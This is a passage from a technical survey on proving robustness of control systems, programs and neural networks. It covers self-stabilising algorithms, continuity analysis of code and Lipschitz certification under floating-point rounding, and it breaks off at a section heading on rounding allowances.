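Computer scientists had already studied recovery, but without measuring how far a system deviates from normal behaviour. Dijkstra's self-stabilising algorithms, from 1974, run on networks of computers that have no central controller and must recover from whatever state a fault leaves them in.

One of Dijkstra's algorithms passes permission to act around a ring of computers. In a ring of three, each computer stores 0, 1 or 2. The first may act when its number equals the third's, and it then adds 1, going from 2 back to 0. Each of the others may act when its number differs from the previous computer's, and it then copies the previous computer's number. From 1, 1, 1, only the first may act, which gives 2, 1, 1. Then only the second may act, and so on around the ring.

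Suppose a fault changes 1, 1, 1 to 1, 2, 1. All three computers may now act, which the algorithm is supposed to prevent. If the first acts, the numbers become 2, 2, 1. If the second acts, they become 1, 1, 1, and if the third acts, they become 1, 2, 2. In each case exactly one computer may act next, so the ring recovers in one step.

Self-stabilising algorithms satisfy the fading inequality for a suitable γ. A finite system has a largest deviation *M* and a longest recovery time *R*. If every fault has a cost of at least 1 and the allowance halves at each step, γ(*c*) = *M* · 2^*R* · *c* is large enough to cover the whole recovery. This bound may be far too large to be useful, because self-stabilisation does not limit how far the system may deviate while it recovers.

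### Checking the inequality and building a controller

Applying the fading function μ for *s* ticks and then for another *t* has the same effect as applying it for *s* + *t* ticks. This makes the inequality easy to check, because a verifier has to store only the current allowance *r*, not every past disturbance. At the next tick, the new allowance is the larger of γ(*I*) and μ(*r*, 1).

The verifier can track *r* alongside the machine's state and search for a reachable combination of the two in which the output cost exceeds *r*. If the costs are whole numbers and *r* falls by 1 at each tick, a machine with 1,000 states and values of *r* from 0 to 50 has at most 51,000 combinations.

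Tabuada, Caliskan and colleagues (2014) prove in *Towards Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* that verification takes pseudo-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the values of the costs rather than in the number of digits needed to write them. Tabuada had earlier described it as polynomial. The difference is unimportant for small costs, but a cost of one million, which takes only seven digits to write, can lead to a million different allowances in the search above.

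If a system fails, an algorithm can look for a controller that makes it pass. This is a game in which the controller chooses a control input at each tick and the environment then chooses a disturbance. An algorithm for such games works as follows:

1. Delete every combination of state and allowance in which the output cost exceeds the allowance.
2. Delete every combination from which, whatever the controller chooses, some disturbance leads to a deleted one.
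3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

If the starting combination is deleted, no controller works for the chosen γ and μ. Otherwise, the controller can always avoid the deleted combinations. Tabuada and colleagues show that the synthesis problem can also be solved in pseudo-polynomial time.

Rungger and Tabuada (2014), in *Discounting the past in robust finite-state systems*, study a discounted version of the inequality. A linear program can verify it in polynomial time, but their method for constructing a controller is approximate, and greater accuracy takes more computation.

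### From a finite model to a physical machine

A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm cannot search them all. Rungger and Tabuada instead search a finite model and use a simulation relation to extend the proof to the physical system. The relation pairs states of the two systems so that the model can match every move of the physical system. In each matching move, the model's disturbance cost must be no higher than the physical system's, and its deviation cost must be no lower. These conditions ensure that if the model satisfies the inequality, so does the physical system.

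An exact match is rarely possible, because rounding a position to a grid introduces an error. If the costs match only to within ε, the physical system still satisfies a weaker inequality, in which 2γ(2*c*) replaces γ(*c*) and the bound includes an extra constant that does not decay over time. For example, if γ(*c*) = 2*c* and ε = 0.1, the new γ is 8*c* and the constant is 0.9.

Rungger and Tabuada get better results for contractive systems, in which old errors shrink at every tick. One of their examples is a robot that should visit eight points in a repeating loop, with neighbouring points 1 unit apart. It receives commands over a wireless link that can lose a message but never two in a row. A lost message leaves the robot with a command of 0. An inner controller makes the position follow

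*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.8*x*(*t*) + command + noise.

The finite model uses a grid with a spacing of 0.1 and ignores the noise. At each tick, the gap between the robot and the model is at most 0.05 from rounding, plus 0.8 times the previous gap, plus the new noise. Without noise, the gap never exceeds 0.25, because 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25.

The synthesis algorithm then only has to handle lost messages, each counted as a disturbance of size 1. It finds a controller with which a lost message can cause a deviation of at most 1.4 from the path at that tick and none at the next, apart from the grid error. For the physical robot, the bound also includes the constant 0.25 and a noise term. If the noise term fades by 10% per tick, noise of 0.01 adds at most 0.1.

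The method therefore separates two design problems, with the inner controller handling small continuous disturbances and the finite-state controller handling lost messages. The argument needs the inner controller because it makes old position errors shrink. The proof also assumes that the link never loses two messages in a row, so it does not cover longer interruptions.

The second example is a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by switching between two configurations. An earlier controller kept the circuit inside a target region, but a disturbance could push it into a state for which the controller had no command. The new controller has a command for every state and brings the circuit back towards the region. But the guarantee is loose, because old errors shrink by only about 0.3% per tick. The bound multiplies each disturbance by more than 333, and even without disturbances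 it allows an error of about 0.06, although the target region is only 0.1 wide in one direction.

### Choosing costs and stating goals

How much the inequality means depends on the costs the designer chooses. If every deviation has a cost of 0, every system passes. If a wrong alarm and a wrong rudder command have the same cost, the proof counts them as equally serious, because the algorithms cannot detect poorly chosen costs.

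Some goals are hard to express as costs. A safety goal requires that something bad never happens, so the designer can assign a cost when it does. A liveness goal requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. There is no moment at which the system has definitely failed, because the answer might still come. Rungger and Tabuada acknowledge that they do not know how to choose costs that express liveness goals. Other researchers compare how many assumptions the environment violates with how many guarantees the system violates, but that approach does not fit the fading inequality.

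In ordinary temporal logic, a requirement such as "the door is always locked" is either true or false. Robust linear temporal logic also distinguishes degrees of failure, so a door that is always locked from some point on violates the requirement less than one that is locked only now and then. A small violation of the design assumptions should then cause at most a small violation of the requirement.

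*A mithrilian approach to safety and robustness of autonomous cyber-physical systems* presents Evrostos, a tool that checks such requirements. For a large class of formulas of length *n*, it needs an automaton with a size of order 3^*n* (about 59,000 for *n* = 10). The previous bound was of order 5^*n* (about 9.8 million), and ordinary temporal logic needs 2^*n* (about 1,000).

### When the model of the machine is wrong

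So far, disturbances have entered through inputs that the designer modelled, but the model of the plant, the machine that the controller operates, may itself be wrong. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) represents such errors as extra transitions, which are moves that the real plant can make but the model omits. A controller tolerates a set of extra transitions if the plant still meets its safety requirement with them added. The controller's robustness is the collection of the largest sets it tolerates.

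Even a small model has a huge number of possible sets of extra transitions. A model of a manufacturing cell with a machine and a one-part buffer has six states and three actions, so there are 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conceivable transitions. The model contains seven of them, and the other 101 can form 2^101 different sets. Most of these sets make no physical sense, for example because they let the machine produce parts without receiving any.

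Shih and colleagues give a large language model the formal models and a written description of the system, and ask it to list the physically plausible faults. A model checker then tests every combination of faults on the list, because two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

The manufacturing controller tolerates 15 of the 18 extra transitions in the list from GPT-5.2. It does not tolerate a failed unloading, in which the part stays in the buffer. The controller treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, so the buffer overflows.

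The second case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some fatal. Its controller tolerates seven of the nine listed transitions, including repeated presses of the enter key. It does not tolerate the transition in which the operator selects electron therapy but the procedure stays at the selection step. Shih and colleagues identify this as the flaw behind the real accidents.

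The third case is the alternating-bit protocol, which sends messages over unreliable links. The analysis finds two largest sets of faults that the protocol can tolerate separately but not together.

The table compares the lists from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shih and colleagues judged by hand which transitions were physically plausible.

| | Manufacturing | Therac-25 | Alternating-bit protocol |
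|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable transitions | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Listed by GPT-5.2 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Of these, plausible | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Listed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 21 | 168 |
| Of these, plausible | 14 | 8 | 60 |
| Plausible and on both lists | 13 | 5 | 5 |

Shorter lists of transitions make the check feasible. The 18 transitions from GPT-5.2 have 262,144 combinations. The 26 from Claude have about 67 million, and checking them did not finish within 24 hours. The check of Claude's 168 transitions for the protocol did not finish either.

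But a short list can leave out real faults. For the protocol, Claude listed 60 plausible transitions and GPT-5.2 listed only five of those, so the completed analysis did not cover the other 55. The model checker's result is correct for the listed faults but gives no guarantee about the rest. It also shows only whether the plant is safe, not how far it strays or how soon it returns.

Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) compute how large a model error an existing controller can tolerate when the plant has continuous states (*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*). They divide the plant's states into cells and construct a controller that chooses a command for each cell. The robustness margin, which can differ from cell to cell, is the largest disturbance the plant can receive after a command while the controller still achieves its goal.

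Suppose the plant is a vehicle on a track that must reach the cell from 0 to 1, and can do so in one step from the cell from 1 to 2. From a cell further away, a command takes it to a position between 1.1 and 1.5. An older method requires the vehicle to land in the cell the model predicts, so the tolerated push is less than 0.1. The new method accepts any position between 0 and 2, because landing in the target cell is just as good, and this raises the limit to 0.5.

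The method finds these larger safe regions by reusing sets that the synthesis algorithm has already computed, such as the cells from which the plant can reach the target within a given number of steps. Ait Si and colleagues prove that their margins are larger than those of the older method.

The four kinds of goal covered are staying in a region, reaching it, eventually staying in it forever, and returning to it again and again. The last three are liveness goals, which the fading inequality cannot easily express. A disturbance within the margin may delay the plant but cannot stop it from reaching its goal.

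## How is robustness proved for ordinary programs?

The methods described so far start from a list of states and transitions, but engineers write most controllers as source code. A program with just two 64-bit variables can have 2^128 states, which is too many to search, so a practical proof has to work from the program's text. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman argue in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012) that many everyday programs compute continuous functions and that a tool can often prove this, using a method they first presented in *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010). They were replying to the software engineer David Parnas, who argued in the 1980s that reliable software is hard to write because programs do not compute continuous functions.

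The method treats numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, so it does not account for rounding errors. The distance between two numbers is their absolute difference, and the distance between two arrays of the same length is the largest absolute difference between elements at the same position.

### The branch rule

Adding and multiplying cannot make a program's output jump. Jumps come from branches, where a tiny change in the input can make the program execute different code. This program adapts an example from Chaudhuri and colleagues:

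```
read x
if x > 2 then y := x/2
else y := −5x + 11
return y
```

An arbitrarily small change in x can flip the condition x > 2 only at x = 2. There, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives −10 + 11 = 1, so the result is the same whichever one the program uses.

In general, "if *b* then *P* else *Q*" is continuous if *P* and *Q* are both continuous and give the same outputs wherever an arbitrarily small change could flip *b*. To apply this rule, the tool turns the condition into a formula for its boundary, here x = 2, and uses the automatic theorem prover Z3 to check whether the two branches can differ there.

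If the third line ended in 12 instead of 11, the program would fail. At x = 2 the formulas would then give 1 and 2. Raising x from 2 to 2.001 would lower the output from 2 to 1.0005, and an even smaller rise would have almost the same effect.

An earlier type system by Reed and Pierce could prove Lipschitz bounds for programs without branches. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, it would assign an infinite *K* to any program with a branch, including the version above that passes.

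For inputs that change in steps, the branches only need to nearly agree. If the input x comes from a sensor with steps of 0.01, the failing program is still *K*-robust, but *K* rises from 5 to 99.5 because the step from 2 to 2.01 changes the output by 0.995. Chaudhuri and colleagues give a similar example, a program that adds 1 to x if x > 0 and otherwise leaves x unchanged. Moving from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 2, so the program is 2-robust on whole numbers, although it is discontinuous on real numbers.

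They usually avoid this complication by treating a whole-number program's inputs as real numbers when proving it robust. The result carries over to whole numbers because every whole number is also a real number. Where that fails, as in the last example, they use a variant of the analysis that requires a condition slightly weaker than continuity.

### Loops and changes of order

If a loop's body is continuous, a tiny change in the input causes only a tiny change after any fixed number of passes. But the change may also cause the loop to make more passes. For example, a loop that halves x while x > 1 stops at 1 if it starts from 2. If it starts from 2.002, it reaches 1.001, makes another pass and stops at 0.5005.

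The loop rule therefore requires that an extra pass would change nothing wherever a tiny change could end the loop earlier or later. The halving loop fails because an extra pass at x = 1 would give 0.5. The rule also requires that no variable outside the set under study can affect those in it, since an outside variable might jump.

Bubble sort satisfies both conditions. It goes through an array repeatedly and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Whole-number counters control its loops, so a small change in the data cannot alter the number of passes. The only risky branch decides whether to swap two items. A tiny change can flip that decision only when the items are equal, and swapping equal items has no effect.

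For example, the array (3.0, 3.1) needs no swap. If a disturbance changes the first item to 3.2, the program swaps the items and outputs (3.1, 3.2). The program takes a different path, but each item of the sorted array is only 0.1 higher than before.

Proving that Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm is robust requires a stronger argument. The algorithm finds the distance from a source to every other node in a network. On each pass, it picks the unvisited node with the smallest distance found so far and checks whether going through it shortens the route to its neighbours. Suppose nodes A and B are both 4 from the source, and node C is 3 from A and 5 from B.

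| Order of visits | Distance to C after one of the two visits | After both |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 7 | 7 |
| B, then A | 9 | 7 |

If the distance to A rises from 4 to 4.01, the algorithm visits B first. After that visit, the recorded distance to C is 9 instead of 7, so a single pass of the loop is not continuous. After both visits, the recorded distance is 7.01, only 0.01 more than before.

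Chaudhuri and colleagues handle this with a rule called epoch induction, which groups all consecutive passes tied for the smallest distance and treats each group as one step. A tiny disturbance can reorder the passes within a group but cannot move a pass from a later group ahead of a pass in an earlier one. Since the order within a group does not affect its result, each group is continuous even though its individual passes are not. The programmer sometimes has to tell the tool how to form the groups.

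### From continuity to a value of *K*

Continuity alone doesn't give a value of *K*, so the second half of the method bounds the slope of the output along every path through the program. If the program is continuous and no path has a slope above *K* in absolute value, the program is *K*-robust. As the input moves gradually from one value to another, the output changes by at most *K* times the distance moved along each path, and it doesn't jump when the program switches paths. In the first program above, the slopes are 1/2 and −5, so *K* is 5.

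When a program has several variables, the tool keeps a table of slope bounds, with one entry for each pair of input and output variables. For two statements in a row, it multiplies their tables, following the chain rule from calculus. For a branch, it compares the tables from the two sides and keeps the larger bound for each pair.

Both halves of the proof are necessary. One program in *Proving Programs Robust* sets z to −2x + y if x ≤ y, and to 3y + x otherwise. The slope analysis gives bounds of 2 for x and 3 for y. But at x = y = 1 the two formulas give −1 and 4, so an arbitrarily small input change there can change z by about 5.

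Sorting algorithms easily get the best possible bound because they move items without doing arithmetic on them, so every path has a slope of at most 1. When a loop does arithmetic, multiplying one table per pass can give a bound that is far too large. In Dijkstra's algorithm, the bound could double at each pass, reaching about a million after 20 passes. *Proving Programs Robust* adds a rule for loops that use each input item at most once. The items' contributions then add up instead of multiplying, which gives *K* = *N* for a network with *N* connections.

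Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the method on 13 algorithms, all of them continuous. The tool proved continuity for 11 and found the smallest possible *K* for nine of those. The table shows some of the results.

| Algorithm | Smallest *K* | *K* proved |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, selection sort, merge sort | 1 | 1 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | *N* | *N* |
| Prim, Kruskal (cheapest network joining all nodes) | *N* | *N* |
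| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths) | *N* | *N*² |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | *N* | exponential in *N*³ |
| Quick Sort | 1 | none |

The failure to prove Quick Sort robust is a limitation of the method, since Quick Sort computes the same function as the other sorting algorithms. The bound for Floyd–Warshall is correct but useless. Nine of the ten programs in *Proving Programs Robust* took less than 1.5 seconds each to analyze on a laptop-class processor of the time, although some of them first had to be rewritten by hand.

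These results also depend on which output is measured and which input changes. A shortest-path program is robust in the length of the route but not in the route itself, because a tiny input change can make it choose a completely different route of almost the same length. The knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a budget, is robust in the items' values but not in the budget. If the only item costs 10 and is worth 100, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.99 reduces the best total from 100 to 0.

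### Code from a car's transmission

The tenth program in *Proving Programs Robust* comes from the software that shifts gears in a car. It reads the speed and the throttle angle, chooses third or fourth gear and sets two pressures. The throttle angle determines a limit, and the program chooses third gear if three times the speed does not exceed that limit. At a speed of 12, increasing the angle from just below 27 to 27 raises the limit from 29 to 41, so the program chooses third gear instead of fourth.

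The first pressure is 1,000 in either gear, and the tool proves it robust. The tool rejects the second pressure, and the paper concludes that this output is discontinuous. But the printed code sets the second pressure to 1,000 whenever the gear is at least 3, which it always is, so this output should be constant too. Either the listing contains a misprint or the tool raised a false alarm. A false alarm is quite possible, because the method checks statements one at a time and the gear does jump. A rejection therefore means only that the tool found no proof. The analysis took 8.8 seconds and 60 calls to the theorem prover, far more than any of the textbook algorithms needed.

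Majumdar and Saha (2009), in *Symbolic Robustness Analysis*, had already studied the transmission code. They compute the largest change in the output that a disturbance of a given size can cause, rather than proving a bound for every size of disturbance. They implemented this on top of a test generator called Splat and evaluated it on two automotive control programs. The tool also produces the inputs that cause the largest change, which engineers can run as tests.

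Their method uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Whenever the program reaches a branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for each. Every path ends with a formula for the output and a list of conditions under which the program takes that path. A numerical optimiser can then search for the two nearby inputs whose outputs differ most. For the four-line program and its faulty variant, a disturbance of up to 0.1 gives these limits:

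| Paths taken by the two runs | Original (11) | Variant (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Both have x > 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both have x ≤ 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The variant's limit of 1.5 may be acceptable for some purposes, so this analysis gives a designer useful information about programs that the branch rule rejects. However, the result holds only for the chosen disturbance size.

### Comparing two runs in one program

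The general technique behind such comparisons is self-composition, which joins two copies of the program, with separate variables, into one larger program. This is needed because an ordinary program verifier checks statements about a single run, such as "the output is never negative", whereas robustness concerns two runs. For the four-line example, the verifier assumes that the inputs satisfy |x₁ − x₂| ≤ *d* and checks that |y₁ − y₂| ≤ 5*d* after both copies run. If the check fails, the verifier can often supply a counterexample. For the variant, one counterexample is x₁ = 2.01 and x₂ = 2, where the outputs differ by 0.995 but the limit is 0.05.

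The hardware check for leaked secrets and the search for *K*-robustness of transducers described earlier also run two copies of a system, but they explore the copies' joint states instead of reasoning about program text.

The main difficulty is the number of path combinations, since a program with 24 paths has 576 ordered pairs of paths. Loops add another difficulty if the verifier runs one whole copy of the program before the other, because it then needs an exact description of what the first loop computed. Running the copies in step is often much easier. For example, if a loop adds up an array whose items each differ by at most *d* between the two runs, the totals differ by at most *i* · *d* after *i* passes. The verifier can prove this one pass at a time without working out either total. This approach fails if the two runs process items in a different order, as in Dijkstra's algorithm,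 and the verifier then needs something like epoch induction.

### A controller does not terminate

These proofs treat a program as a function that reads its input, computes a result and stops. This is their most serious limitation for embedded systems, because a controller repeats this cycle for as long as the machine runs, and values stored in one cycle affect the next. *Proving Programs Robust* leaves such programs to future work.

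A proof about one cycle can establish very little about a long run. Suppose each cycle multiplies a stored value by a constant and then adds the latest sensor reading. The table shows what remains of a single error of size 1 in the stored value.

| Constant | Error after 1 cycle | Error after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 13,781 |

All three programs are continuous, and their *K* for one cycle is at most 1.1, but the effect of an error fades only in the first. With a constant of 1, errors never fade, so a sensor that always reads 0.01 too high adds 10 to the total error every second at 1,000 cycles per second. Proving that a program recovers from errors requires an argument about the whole sequence of cycles, such as one using the fading allowance in the previous section.

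In *CLSE*, Majumdar, Saha and colleagues give a partial solution by analysing a fixed number of cycles. They also include the plant in the analysis, so the controller's commands affect its later sensor readings. Their tool tracks two runs together, one with perfect sensors and one with sensor errors up to a given size, and bounds how far apart the plant's states can get.

The robustness analysis was applied to a controller of about 50 lines of C with two execution paths, connected to a plant with two state variables. Each sensor could be wrong by up to 0.01. The table shows the larger of the two deviations and the time the analysis took.

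| Initial range of each state variable | 50 cycles | 75 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.059 (20 min) | 0.081 (60 min) |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.064 (40 min) | 0.093 (74 min) |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.084 (65 min) | 0.151 (91 min) |

The deviation reaches 15 times the sensor error and is still larger after 75 cycles than after 50, so these results do not show whether it levels off. Longer runs soon require much more computation, because even a program with two paths has 2^50 possible sequences of paths over 50 cycles. This controller was easier to analyze because it settled quickly and then stayed on one path. Majumdar and colleagues identify the growth in the number of paths as the main weakness of symbolic execution and suggest merging similar paths, which loses some precision.

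### Inputs that arrive late

Programs in Lustre, a language for embedded systems, run indefinitely, reading and writing one value of each signal per tick, so they have no final result. In *Determining Robustness of Synchronous Programs under Stuttering*, Bondin and Pace (2014) study what happens when the inputs to these programs slow down. They model a late input as a repeated value, because a program often rereads the old value when a sensor has no new reading.

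They define four kinds of robustness. Suppose a program normally outputs *p*, *q*, *r* for the inputs *a*, *b*, *c*, and now each input arrives twice. A question mark stands for any value.

| Property | Required output |
|---|---|
| Stretch | *p p q q r r* |
| Stutter | *p*, *q*, *r* in order, each repeated any number of times |
| Fast-enough | *? p ? q ? r* |
| Immediate-at-first | *p ? q ? r ?* |

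Stretch robustness implies the other three, but it is not always desirable. A program that reports when a signal rises from 0 to 1 should report each rise once, even if the signal then stays at 1 longer than expected. Such a program is immediate-at-first robust but not stretch robust.

Robustness to late inputs and robustness to wrong inputs do not imply each other. The latch is stretch robust, because reading the same 1 twice has the same effect as reading it once, but it is not *K*-robust for any *K*. The two-step delay is 1-robust but not stretch robust. When every input arrives twice, it still responds after two ticks, but stretch robustness would require it to respond after four.

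A toggle switch, which reverses its output whenever it reads a 1, has none of the four properties in general. If it starts at 1 and reads 1, 0, 0, it outputs 0, 0, 0. If the 1 arrives twice, the output becomes 0, 1, 1, 1 and stays wrong until another input corrects it. The stored mode in the adder-subtractor has the same weakness. But if every input arrives exactly three times, the second reversal cancels the first and the third restores the right value. Bondin and Pace prove that under this condition the toggle is fast-enough and immediate-at-first robust.

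Robustness proofs for ordinary programs use two methods. One derives the program's robustness from that of its parts. For example, operations without memory are stretch robust, and connecting stretch-robust parts without feedback gives a stretch-robust program. The other method turns the program into a finite-state machine and examines its transitions. A machine is stretch robust if, whenever an input takes it to a new state, repeating that input leaves it in that state and gives the same output again.

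Bondin and Pace tried both methods on six small programs, including an adder, two kinds of switch and two registers. Together the methods determined whether each program was stretch robust. A manual analysis had found which properties held at every rate of slowdown, and the two methods together missed only one of these, the stutter robustness of one register.

These proofs cover runs of any length, unlike the analysis of a fixed number of cycles. But the finite-state method works only for programs whose signals are all true or false. Both methods also assume that every input slows down by the same amount, so they would not cover a transmission controller that receives an old speed reading together with a new throttle angle.

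## Does a robustness proof for a neural network hold for the version that runs?

Most proofs about neural networks assume that numbers have unlimited precision, as do the continuity proofs for ordinary programs. A computer rounds almost every result, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a robustness guarantee proved for the ideal network can fail for the running one, but that it holds for both if the proof includes a large enough margin for rounding error.

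### How a network decides

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each number that a layer produces is a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, with fixed weights. Between layers, the networks in this section usually replace every negative number with 0, an operation known as ReLU. The last layer gives one score for each possible answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score.

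A very small network with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ might compute

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂),

and then give answer A a score of 2*h*₁ and answer B a score of *h*₂. For the input (0.5, 1), *h*₁ is 1.5 and *h*₂ is 0. The scores are 3 and 0, so the network chooses A.

A network is locally robust at a given input if its decision stays the same for every input within a radius ε of that input. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 allows a change of 0.3 in one pixel or of about 0.01 in every pixel.

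The property is local because a useful classifier, like the thermostat, has to change its answer somewhere and so cannot be robust everywhere. As with *K*-robustness, a robust answer can still be wrong, so researchers often report the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and provably robust.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A network's decision can jump, but its scores cannot if it computes with real numbers and has only layers like those above. Let *L* be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the winning score and a rival's score. If the input moves by at most ε, this difference changes by at most *L* · ε. The decision therefore stays the same if, for every rival,

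winning score − rival score > *L* · ε.

A verifier that confirms this condition can issue a certificate, a statement that it has proved local robustness for that input and radius. Given *L*, the check takes only one run of the network and a few comparisons.

To find *L*, the verifier calculates the most each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and multiplies the results. ReLU never increases a distance, so only the weights determine *L*. In the small network, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2, and the difference 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ changes by at most √5 times the change in *h*₁ and *h*₂. This gives *L* = √10, or about 3.16. At the input (0.5, 1), the scores differ by 3, so the verifier can certify any radius below 3/3.16, or about 0.95. The nearest input at which the scores tie is (−0.25, 0.25), at a distance of 1.06, so the certificate is correct but its radius is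 slightly smaller than it could be.

In a deep network, this caution can make certificates useless. If each of ten layers can triple a distance, *L* is 59,049, and even a lead of 10 points certifies a radius of only 0.00017. Engineers therefore train networks to have a small *L* and a large lead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks near one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The first, an ordinary network, has a lead of 10.2 points but loses it within a distance of about 0.07. The second, built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24.

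The method does not suit every kind of network. Standard attention layers, which are central to language models, have no Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input by one another. Brau and colleagues know of no network with such layers whose certified radii are comparable to those of the image classifiers. For other text classifiers, Abad Rocamora and colleagues have bounded each layer's Lipschitz constant under a version of edit distance, so they can certify that the answer will not change within a certain number of edits.

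### A certifier with a proof of its own

The program that issues robustness certificates can itself contain errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several in a widely used certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021.

The most serious error made *L* too small. The older program estimated each layer's stretch with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a vector until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. After each step, the program divided the vector by its length to keep the numbers manageable, first adding 0.000000001 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights were very small, the added number was larger than the length, so the vector shrank at every step. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the program computed a stretch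 of about 0.0000094 instead of 0.00001.

An *L* that is too small makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues prepared a classifier of handwritten digits that exposed this error. The older certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, Tobler and colleagues found another image within that radius that the classifier labelled differently.

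A second error was that when all the scores were tied, the program certified the input at any radius, although the input lay exactly on the boundary between answers. A third was that rounding made the program compute an *L* of 0 for extremely small weights, and it then certified everything.

Even without such errors, the power method is risky because it approaches the true stretch from below, so a program that stops early gets a value that is too small. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the stretch from above. The program multiplies the matrix by its own transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged), which squares the stretch, and repeats this on the result several times. It then computes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never less than that matrix's stretch, and takes one further square root for each multiplication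 to undo the squaring.

For the first layer of the small network, whose true stretch is 1.4142, the method gives these bounds:

| Multiplications | Bound on the stretch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.682 |
| 2 | 1.542 |
| 3 | 1.477 |
| 12 | 1.4143 |

Stopping early costs only precision, because every value in the table is safe to use.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification. The specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the radius changes the decision. The program computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no hidden rounding errors. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the two behind Gram iteration.

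The resulting certificates are nearly as strong as unverified ones. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, which is 0.02 percentage points less than the older certifier. Attacks on the same network showed that at most 97.46% of the images could be robust, so the status of 1.72% remained unknown.

Computing with exact fractions is slow, however. The constants took 17 minutes to compute for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, although each later certificate took only about 8 milliseconds. The specification also describes a network that computes with real numbers, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that actual networks do not.

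### Why a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant

Most neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and can represent at most 2^32 different values. Such a network is therefore a discrete system, and its output changes in jumps.

The effect is easier to see with coarser rounding. Suppose a program rounds every number to the nearest multiple of 0.1.

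| Two inputs | Difference | Rounded values | Output change ÷ input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0499 and 0.0501 | 0.0002 | 0 and 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.04999 and 0.05001 | 0.00002 | 0 and 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 0.049999 and 0.050001 | 0.000002 | 0 and 0.1 | 50,000 |

The ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach 0.05 from opposite sides, so no Lipschitz constant works for all real inputs.

If the inputs also have finitely many bits, they cannot get arbitrarily close, so a constant exists, but it is far too large to be useful. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.05 are about 0.0000000037 apart, so the constant for this program is about 27 million. With that constant, a lead of 3 points would certify a radius of about 0.0000001. The thermostat had the same problem because a finer sensor raised the smallest possible *K*.

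Floating-point rounding is much finer than 0.1, but it can still break properties that hold for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides *x* by 1 + |*x*|, and with real numbers it never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of 15.00000286 is about 0.93749994. The result falls by about 0.00000006 when it should rise by about 0.00000001.

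### Why the order of additions matters

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. A computer that calculates

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

from left to right loses the 1 in the first addition and gets 0. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1.

One number in a network's first layer may be the sum of 3,072 products. Parallel processors split such sums into groups, and different machines can group them differently. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that some software also switches between methods for the same type of layer, depending on the workload. ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive a network, does not record the order of operations. One file can therefore describe several networks that give slightly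 different results.

A bound on the ideal network therefore need not hold for the deployed one. Many verifiers compute a range for each score, and carefully written ones round the ends of the range outward so that it contains the exact value. In the example above, a narrow range around 1 would contain the exact answer but not the 0 that one of the machines computes. A verifier that reproduces one machine's rounding may still give wrong results for another. Murray notes that researchers have deliberately built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment in which they run.

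The verifier may also check a converted copy of the network instead of the program that will run, and each conversion can introduce differences. *TorchLean* (2026) proposes using a single mathematical definition of the network for both execution and verification.

### Adding an allowance for rounding

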